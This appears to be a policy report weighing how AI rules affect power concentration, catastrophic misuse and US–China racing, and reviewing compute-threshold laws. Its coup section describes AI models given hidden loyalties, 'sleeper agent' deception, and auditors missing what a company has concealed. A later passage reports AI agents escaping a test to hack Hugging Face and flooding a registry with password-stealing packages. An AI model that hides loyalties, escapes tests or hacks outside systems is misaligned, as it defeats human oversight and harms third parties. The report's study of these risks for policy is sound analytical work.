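# How AI policies trade off concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and great-power racing

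## What are the three dangers, and why can a remedy for one make another worse?

AI policy is the set of laws, export rules, subsidies and agreements with which governments try to shape how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate over the most capable systems concerns three dangers. Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or countries use AI to gain control that others cannot check. Catastrophic misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, above all through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Great-power racing means that states, chiefly the United States and China, rush AI development for fear of falling behind, at the expense of safety and stability. Most government tools change who can build or use a powerful model, so a measure aimed at one danger tends to affect the other two, sometimes making them worse.

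### How companies make and sell models

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. This process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the model responds well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The finished weights are in effect a file, and whoever holds it can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

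The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through apps or to customers' own programs. Because customers never get the weights, the company can record requests, block some of them and close accounts. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers give up those controls and cannot take the weights back.

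Both ways of doing business depend on chips that very few firms can make. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print the finest circuits. A newcomer would need a design that can run existing AI software, a factory costing tens of billions of dollars, and ASML's machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the data centres that most developers use. Chips are convenient to regulate because so few firms make them or rent them out, officials can count them, satellites can spot some of the largest sites, and a chip in use by one user is unavailable to others.

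### Concentration of power

High training costs reduce the number of companies developing frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, likens frontier development to a natural monopoly because it requires huge sums up front but each further customer adds little cost. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. A large market share becomes dangerous when outside checks fail. LawAI, drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, describes one way this happens, in which firms in concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to weaken the agencies that oversee them.

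Governments can gain unchecked power by buying AI tools as well as by building them. The American company Clearview AI scraped billions of images from platforms such as Facebook to build a face-recognition service. US police had run nearly a million searches on it by 2023, and few states, including Massachusetts, had restricted police use of the technology. The case is modest, but it fits the definition because officials gained a new power to identify strangers, and in most places no legislature had limited it.

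Between countries, concentration of power means one state dominates the rest. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might put a single country that far ahead. Whoever controlled that country's AI would then hold power over people abroad who have no vote there.

In Forethought's account of a coup, AI removes an old limit on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do their jobs. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might accept this without deciding what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The same leader could fill ministries with AI that prioritizes presidential directives, and strikes or resignations would then put much less pressure on the leader.

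This kind of loyalty can be hidden. The head of an AI company who had replaced the engineers with obedient systems could order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the systems that armies buy. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought grants that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that detection methods will improve. But it worries that auditors whose AI is weaker than the company's will miss what the company has hidden.

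A small group could also gain power just by having the best AI systems to itself. With AI far better than human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, the group could seize other people's military machines, build its own quickly, or find the weak points in a constitution. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so control of part of an army might be enough. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check.

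All this rests on argument and scenarios, and it assumes AI far more capable than that of April 2025. The open and hidden loyalties also require governments and armies to give AI systems real authority. Exclusive access requires only a wide and lasting gap between what a few insiders can use and what everyone else can. Forethought expects safety concerns to widen that gap, because companies will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public, and the people who decide to withhold them will still have them.

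### Catastrophic misuse

The benefit of withholding a model depends on its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing tools, especially the internet, already allow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this for biological weapons. They were concerned that a person without training could learn to make a virus from its published genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, gave them a stocked laboratory and safety training, and had them work alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling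 pieces of DNA and producing a standard laboratory virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on cell culture, 68.8% to 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

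The trial suggests that mid-2025 chatbots are unlikely to give untrained people a very large boost, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and with so few finishers they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial shows little about later models. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific systems that make far fewer sequence errors, the kind of mistake that held their participants back, and they warn against reading the result as a worst case. They also did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. However, the trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

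Results from tests at a computer are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between the two studies' results suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier in 2025, but that barrier protects much more against novices than against people who already have the skill.

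Cyberattacks leave a fuller record, because security firms count both the software flaws that are published and those that attackers are known to have used. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

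The number of flaws known to be used in attacks has grown more slowly than the number published. For the first half of 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's own review (Garrity, 2026), lists 495 flaws newly known to have been used in attacks, 10% more than in the previous six months, while publications rose 45%. The ratio of flaws newly known to be exploited to flaws published had fallen to 1.4%, from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Anthropic's search programme, Project Glasswing, had led to 126 published flaws, of which attackers had used one.

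It is easy to read too much into the low ratio. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the 2026 figures are incomplete, as Garrity says. The people who run the website Zero Day Clock refuse to calculate the ratio, because publications rose partly when more organisations gained the right to file them. Even if attackers use only a small share of published flaws, the number they use can grow as the total grows. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found published flaws up 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up 37%. Google's analysts put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The firms count different things, but they agree that attackers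 are using more flaws.

These counts don't measure how often attackers used AI. The 1,061 AI-found flaws come from people who report what they find, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason not to report it. Attackers had already used 23% of the exploited flaws by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. That share should have risen if attackers were using AI to find flaws much faster than defenders, so the drop is indirect evidence that they weren't. But the median time from publication to known attack also fell, from 120 days to 80, so defenders had less time to install fixes. Garrity leaves open whether the rate of attack will rise as the strongest hacking models become more widely available.

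### Great-power racing

A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon has a reason to hurry and to treat safety rules as a handicap. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most intellectual work. By September 2026 President Trump's slogan was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both and argues that such a race exposes the country that starts it to three risks.

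One danger of racing is losing, since at most one side can win. Another is war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance and enter a crisis expecting to win. The need for speed also tempts armies to let machines make more decisions, perhaps even about using nuclear weapons. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the advanced chips and whose status the two powers already dispute. Critics of racing consider the gravest risk to be that humans lose control of AI more intelligent than they are. Racing leaves less time for research on making such systems do what their designers intend, discourages the rivals from cooperating on that research, and rewards whoever drops precautions.

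Supporters of racing argue that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, a point Rendall and colleagues take from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opponents reply that the lead may never be comfortable, that a rival may attack before it grows, and that the present US administration has shown little interest in using it that way. The argument about war is partly speculative. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligent AI, which would remove much of the reason to strike first.

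Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor, at least in public, a Chinese drive for superintelligence, and they trace most of the race narrative to American sources. Public evidence can miss a secret programme, but if they are right, American policy can turn China into the rival Washington fears, because Beijing may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing.

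*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American victory in the race, meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, could end democracy in the United States. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, a premise of the case for racing: that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of its own country, making a coup far more likely. A government racing in secret would also have left courts, legislators and voters little time to set limits. The argument depends on the advantage being decisive. If AI improves gradually and spreads across borders, no state gains such an advantage, but the case for racing weakens too.

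Whether states can avoid the trap depends on what each expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome it considers equally bad. A self-interested United States would then build it, but would hold back if the 20% were 5%. They model the choice as a simple game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine. The payoffs are illustrative, and a state that expected more from racing alone would need to be more confident that its rival would hold back.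 Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit, matters because it can raise *p*.

### Where the remedies collide

Suppose a company trains a model that finds serious software flaws much faster than human experts can. If the company sells access only to vetted customers, by choice or by government order, criminals have a harder time getting the model, but the company, the approved customers and the officials who draw up the list gain an ability that nobody else has. If the company publishes the weights instead, small firms, universities and foreign governments can use the model without asking permission, but so can criminals, on their own machines, where no one sees their requests. LawAI describes the same conflict more generally, saying that more open-weight models could ease worries about concentrated power but would make malicious users harder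 to stop and rules harder to enforce. Limiting dangerous capabilities often requires a central authority strong enough to police the limit, which itself concentrates power.

The size of the sacrifice depends on the model. If a chatbot improves a novice's chances in the laboratory as little as the 2025 trial suggests, restricting it to stop that novice adds little safety. With much stronger models, both wide access and restriction become riskier, because the abilities that would make a model dangerous in a terrorist's hands are often the ones that would make exclusive control of it valuable to a general or a chief executive.

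Both restricting and publishing AI technology can have opposing effects on a rival power. Closed weights and chip controls may slow Chinese developers by denying them models and chips they could use. They can also push those developers to make their own chips and find more efficient methods; LawAI mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficiency as a possible unintended result of limited access to computing power. Publishing weights gives the rival a working model, but it also shrinks the exclusive lead that the rival might otherwise fear and race to match.

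A single national AI project shows all of these pressures together. A government might merge its leading laboratories behind military-grade security to stop terrorists and foreign spies from stealing the weights, which would reduce misuse if it worked. But in Forethought's most detailed coup scenario, the director of such a project replaces the human researchers with AI that answers to one person. Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma for the government that runs the project. If spies can get in, a rival country keeps pace and the lead disappears, but if they cannot, the rival has a stronger reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

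## How can a policy be scored against all three dangers?

Supporters of an AI policy tend to argue for it based on the danger they most want to reduce. A fair comparison needs separate scores for concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and great-power racing, all given on the same terms.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four broad strategies as low, mid or high risk for loss of control over AI, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rated a US national project to build advanced AI low on misuse but high on war and authoritarian rule, while they rated leaving companies mostly alone high on misuse and mid on the other two. The ratings are their own judgement, and the best ones went to the international halt they favour, so the ratings' value depends on the reasoning behind them.

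In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores the text of an AI policy separately on five goals, including antitrust, national security, and safety and security. The scores measure how strongly the text emphasises each goal, not whether the law would achieve it. Several of the experts they interviewed warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as wording.

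### The scale

A policy's score on each danger runs from −2 (clearly worsens it) to +2 (clearly reduces it). A score of 0 means little change, and −1 or +1 means a real but limited change. The scores are this report's own judgement, based on the mechanism, evidence and precedent given with them, and a careful reader could reasonably move many of them by a point.

Each score has a confidence level. High confidence means direct evidence or a close precedent supports the score and informed critics mostly accept its direction. Medium confidence means the mechanism is well supported but people dispute how large its effect would be or how long it would last. Low confidence means the case rests mostly on argument. Where people dispute even the direction, the score is a range, such as −1 to +1.

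The baseline is the world of late 2026 without the policy, projected to about 2030. For a rule already in force, the baseline is the world without that rule. A policy can score positively even if a danger grows, as long as the danger would have grown faster without it. The scores assume the level of enforcement that governments could plausibly manage. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists, who agreed that whether AI rules last would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their technical details or scope.

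Details can reverse a score, so each design of a policy gets its own row. LawAI offers seven factors for telling designs apart:

- Whether a rule prevents harm or responds to it. Prevention is worth more when nobody can undo the harm, but lawmakers must then predict it.
- Whether it weakens attackers or strengthens their targets. LawAI prefers strengthening targets where possible, though it sees no such option for nuclear weapons.
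- Whether it concentrates or spreads power, which can differ between chips, cloud services and applications.
- How far upstream it applies. A rule on chips restricts medical research as much as weapons work, while a rule on uses is more precise but requires someone to watch the users.
- Whether anyone can enforce it. A high chance of getting caught deters more than a heavy penalty.
- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether developer, seller or user.
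- Whether regulation is the right tool at all, given alternatives such as technical standards, government purchasing and antitrust cases.

The factors often conflict. A chip rule, for example, is fairly easy to enforce but blunt.

Many policies take power from companies and give it to the state. Such a policy gets one concentration score for its net effect, with a note of who loses power and who gains it. For instance, a licensing office may stop a company from deciding alone to release a dangerous model. The net effect may be positive if courts can overrule the office and it must publish its reasons, but it is probably negative if the office answers to one politician who can also use it to punish critics.

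### Market shares and concentration of power

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, two equal firms give 5,000, and ten equal firms give 1,000. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), US antitrust agencies presume that a merger of competitors is illegal if it raises the index by more than a set amount and leaves it above 1,800, a threshold that guidelines from 2023 lowered from 2,500. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept those guidelines.

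For AI, the result depends heavily on what one counts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for language-model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the newer figure moderately concentrated, but it is above the 1,800 line. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, gets only about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The same study gets about 490 by counting the frontier models each developer released in 2025, and 5,539 for 2026 by grouping models by country, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models.

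*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships instead of sales and gets an index of about 540 for computing hardware on the same 10,000-point scale. The paper warns that revenue shares would probably show more concentration. They would in at least AI chip design, where Nvidia's share of 80% or more alone puts the index at 6,400 or higher.

The main problem is that market shares don't measure who can overrule the firms that hold them, and better data would not fix this. Two countries could each have two AI companies that split the market evenly, giving both an index of 5,000. If courts, independent audits and protected whistleblowers check the companies in one country, while both companies in the other take orders from the president, power is far more concentrated in the second. Clearview AI's sales to the police and a secret loyalty planted in a model would also leave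 the index almost unchanged. The concentration score therefore starts with shares of chips, models and customers, then accounts for who can inspect, refuse, appeal against or replace the people in control.

### The number of holders and catastrophic misuse

A model that almost nobody would abuse can still be very dangerous once enough people have it. Suppose that *N* people or groups can use a dangerous model, and that each has the same small probability *p* of carrying out a mass attack with it by 2030, independently of the others. The chance that none of them attacks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is about 0.1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a thousand and 63% with 10,000.

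The formula assumes that the holders' chances are independent, but all of them use the same model. If its instructions for making a pathogen are wrong, they are wrong for everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the instructions work and a 90% chance that they are useless. If they work, each holder has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, so each holder's overall probability is still one in 10,000. With 10,000 holders, the chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of attacks is still one, because about ten holders will succeed if the instructions work. Shared flaws make it more likely that no attack happens, but also more likely that several happen if one does.

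Defences such as screening DNA orders or repairing software faster can lower *p*. If they cut it to one in 100,000, then 10,000 holders would produce a 9.5% chance of an attack, the same as 1,000 holders would at the original *p*. Wider access can also lower *p* as it raises *N*, because some holders are defenders. A hospital that can run the model, for example, may find the weaknesses in its own systems before a criminal does. If *p* fell tenfold whenever *N* rose tenfold, the chance of an attack would barely change. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in biology, where they think weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

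Misuse risk also depends on who holds the weights. Ten thousand vetted laboratories are less dangerous than 10,000 anonymous downloaders, and a thief who copies the weights is a holder no one vetted. Some attackers would succeed with existing tools, so marginal risk matters too. The misuse score therefore reflects who gains or loses access compared with the baseline, and how much easier or harder an attack becomes for them.

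### Rivals who cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, and taking fewer precautions gains a team little.

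Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. The cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

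If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses *s* equal to the lead divided by *e*, again up to 1, so a team far ahead can afford full precautions and a team with a rival close behind cannot. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
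| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

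In this model, teams cannot make binding agreements, and the knowledge that does harm is about each other's capability. A team that discovers its rival is nearly level has a reason to cut corners. Verification can instead make a state more confident that its rival is keeping a promise to hold back, which gives it less reason to cut corners. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore affect a race quite differently from letting inspectors check an agreed limit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

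The model is a rough guide to the United States and China. It assumes that the only possible disaster is an accident, not a war or a coup, that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that the race ends with the first success. Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real countries, so the percentages are only illustrations. The racing score uses four factors from the model that a policy can change: hostility, the number of close rivals, the advantage of skipping precautions, and what rivals know about one another.

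### What experts expect by 2030

None of these models shows how likely the dangers are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for a world that adds no new measures against AI risks and for one that takes "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Three of the risks come close to the three dangers:

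| Risk in the survey | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 18% (12–25%) | 11% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% (15–28%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% (12–22%) | 7% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the dangers as they would be without new measures. The experts expected pragmatic measures to help most against competitive dynamics and least against power centralization, which one of them called "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert may have imagined a different package. That may explain part of the difference, and it means the expected reductions in risk do not show the effect of any particular policy.

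The levels deserve caution too. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. For each of these three risks, 68 to 84 specialists in that risk gave ratings. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%, but they used a much higher threshold of around 800 million deaths. The survey's categories are also broader than the three dangers: power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and competitive dynamics includes rivalry between companies. The experts answered between September and November 2025, a year before the baseline used for the scores and before the 2026 surge in published software flaws.

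### Two licensed firms

Suppose Congress passed a law under which only two named companies could train the largest AI models in the United States. The law could do only that, or it could also require the two companies to let others adapt their models and sell access to them, and add outside audits and limits on government control.

| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
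|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, no other duties | −2 (medium confidence) | +1 (low) | −1 to +1 (low) |
| Two firms, with shared access and outside checks | −1 (low) | +1 (low) | −1 to +1 (low) |

The closest analysis, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is a self-described rough note on a single project rather than two. It argues that such a project would face fewer rivals able to expose its misconduct, have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and work more closely with the government. Two firms would keep some competition, but they and the officials who chose them would gain the power that other developers lost. If the firms split the market evenly, the index would be 5,000, against 2,086 for language-model services today. Shared access and audits would soften the effect, but Forethought notes that these safeguards depend on policy and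 are easier to reverse than competition. The score therefore rises only to −1.

For misuse, having only two firms means fewer places to steal weights from and fewer companies whose safeguards could fail. But a law that binds only US developers would do little about models from elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. Forethought adds that a more valuable target might attract more serious attacks.

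It is unclear even whether the law would ease or intensify the race. If the two firms received most of the country's chips, the American lead might grow, and in the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and American politicians who had justified the law as a way to beat China might find it harder to slow down later. Forethought tentatively thinks centralising would probably intensify the race, and Barnett and Scher's ratings suggest more confidence that a national project would raise the risk of war.

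Adding the three scores is unreliable because they are ranks, and no evidence shows that a step from −1 to −2 on concentration of power does as much harm as a step from 0 to +1 on misuse does good. Adding them also gives every danger the same weight, which is a value judgement. With racing at 0, the midpoint of its range, the first design totals −1 and the second 0, the same as doing nothing. Someone who counts misuse three times as heavily would get +1 for the first design and think it an improvement. Carvão and colleagues make the same point about their own tool, citing work on climate policy in which small changes in weights led to very different conclusions.

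The dangers also affect one another. A race gives companies a reason to weaken their safeguards against misuse, and a terrorist attack could give a president an excuse for emergency powers. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes they studied are probably correlated, but they did not estimate the joint probability.

The second design is better than the first on concentration of power and no worse on the other two dangers, so anyone who accepts the scores should prefer it, however they weigh the three dangers. Whether either design is better than no law depends on how much extra concentration of power a person would accept for a modest and uncertain reduction in misuse.

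## What do compute thresholds do to each danger?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It restricts developers much less than a law that licenses two firms, because anyone may still train a model of any size. Developers above the threshold typically have to assess the model's dangers, publish information about it and report serious accidents. Lawmakers use compute because developers can calculate it before training, when a model's abilities are still uncertain.

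### Estimating training compute

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer uses, how many operations each chip can perform in a second, what share of that speed it achieves in practice, and how long training lasts. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

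20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26. The same chips would pass the European threshold after about two weeks and the Californian one after about 145 days.

Outsiders who don't know what chips a company used can estimate training compute from the model instead. For the most common design, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. A model with 500 billion weights that reads 20 trillion tokens also needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only part of their weights for each token and need less.

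Neither method is exact. If the chips achieved 30% or 50% of their top speed, the total would be 4.7 or 7.8 × 10^25. That difference doesn't change the result here, but it could for a model close to a threshold. The total also depends on what the law counts. California includes the compute for later fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The EU also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data.

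### Three laws and a repealed order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold outlasted it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order.

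The main laws now in place compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a short report and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety plan | Large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents |
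| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to be dangerous enough to warrant the duties. Its developer can argue that it is not, and the European Commission can impose the duties on a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

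California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide how much it requires of them. A large developer must publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine the company for breaking the plan but not for setting low standards in it. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, which is a rough test of marginal risk.

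Both American states weakened their bills before passing them. California cut its top penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California State Assembly, 2025). New York reduced its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's financial regulator will have a new office that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier law too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal action could still overturn all of these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

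The EU has so far enforced its AI rules mostly by requesting information. Its AI Office gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

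In the best-known of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents had flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI) describes both cases. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

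Three of the four kinds of incident that Californian developers must report involve physical harm that has already happened. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone died or was injured. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident rather than deliberate misuse, but the same requirement would keep officials from hearing about thefts that make misuse and racing worse.

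California is now revising SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A new bill would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the rules to more developers (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### How well compute tracks danger

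A compute line is useful only if models above it are more dangerous than models below it. That relationship weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A model that only just crosses California's line today takes about 10^26 FLOP. By the end of 2028, two years from now, a developer could match it with a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model would not trigger California's requirements and would barely cross the European line.

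The speed of this drift is uncertain. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the tenfold fall takes almost four and a half years instead of two. Fixed thresholds also cover too much, because they still apply to older, less efficient models that are no longer dangerous by current standards.

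Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, makes the problem worse. A company can train a very large model, have it answer millions of questions and train a small model on the answers. The small model may copy much of the large one's ability using far less than 10^26 FLOP. A rival can do the same through an ordinary customer account. The original RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, tried to close this gap by covering any model distilled from one above the threshold.

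Training compute also leaves out the work a model does after training. A model can reason for a long time before it answers, or many copies can work on a problem together. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A model just below the threshold running on thousands of chips may do more damage than a model above it running on a single server.

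Some dangerous models fall outside the laws regardless of training compute. California's law covers only models that developers train on broad data for general use, so it exempts specialised biology models like those Hong and colleagues pointed to, even above 10^26 operations. Biden's order did cover such models, through its lower threshold for biological data.

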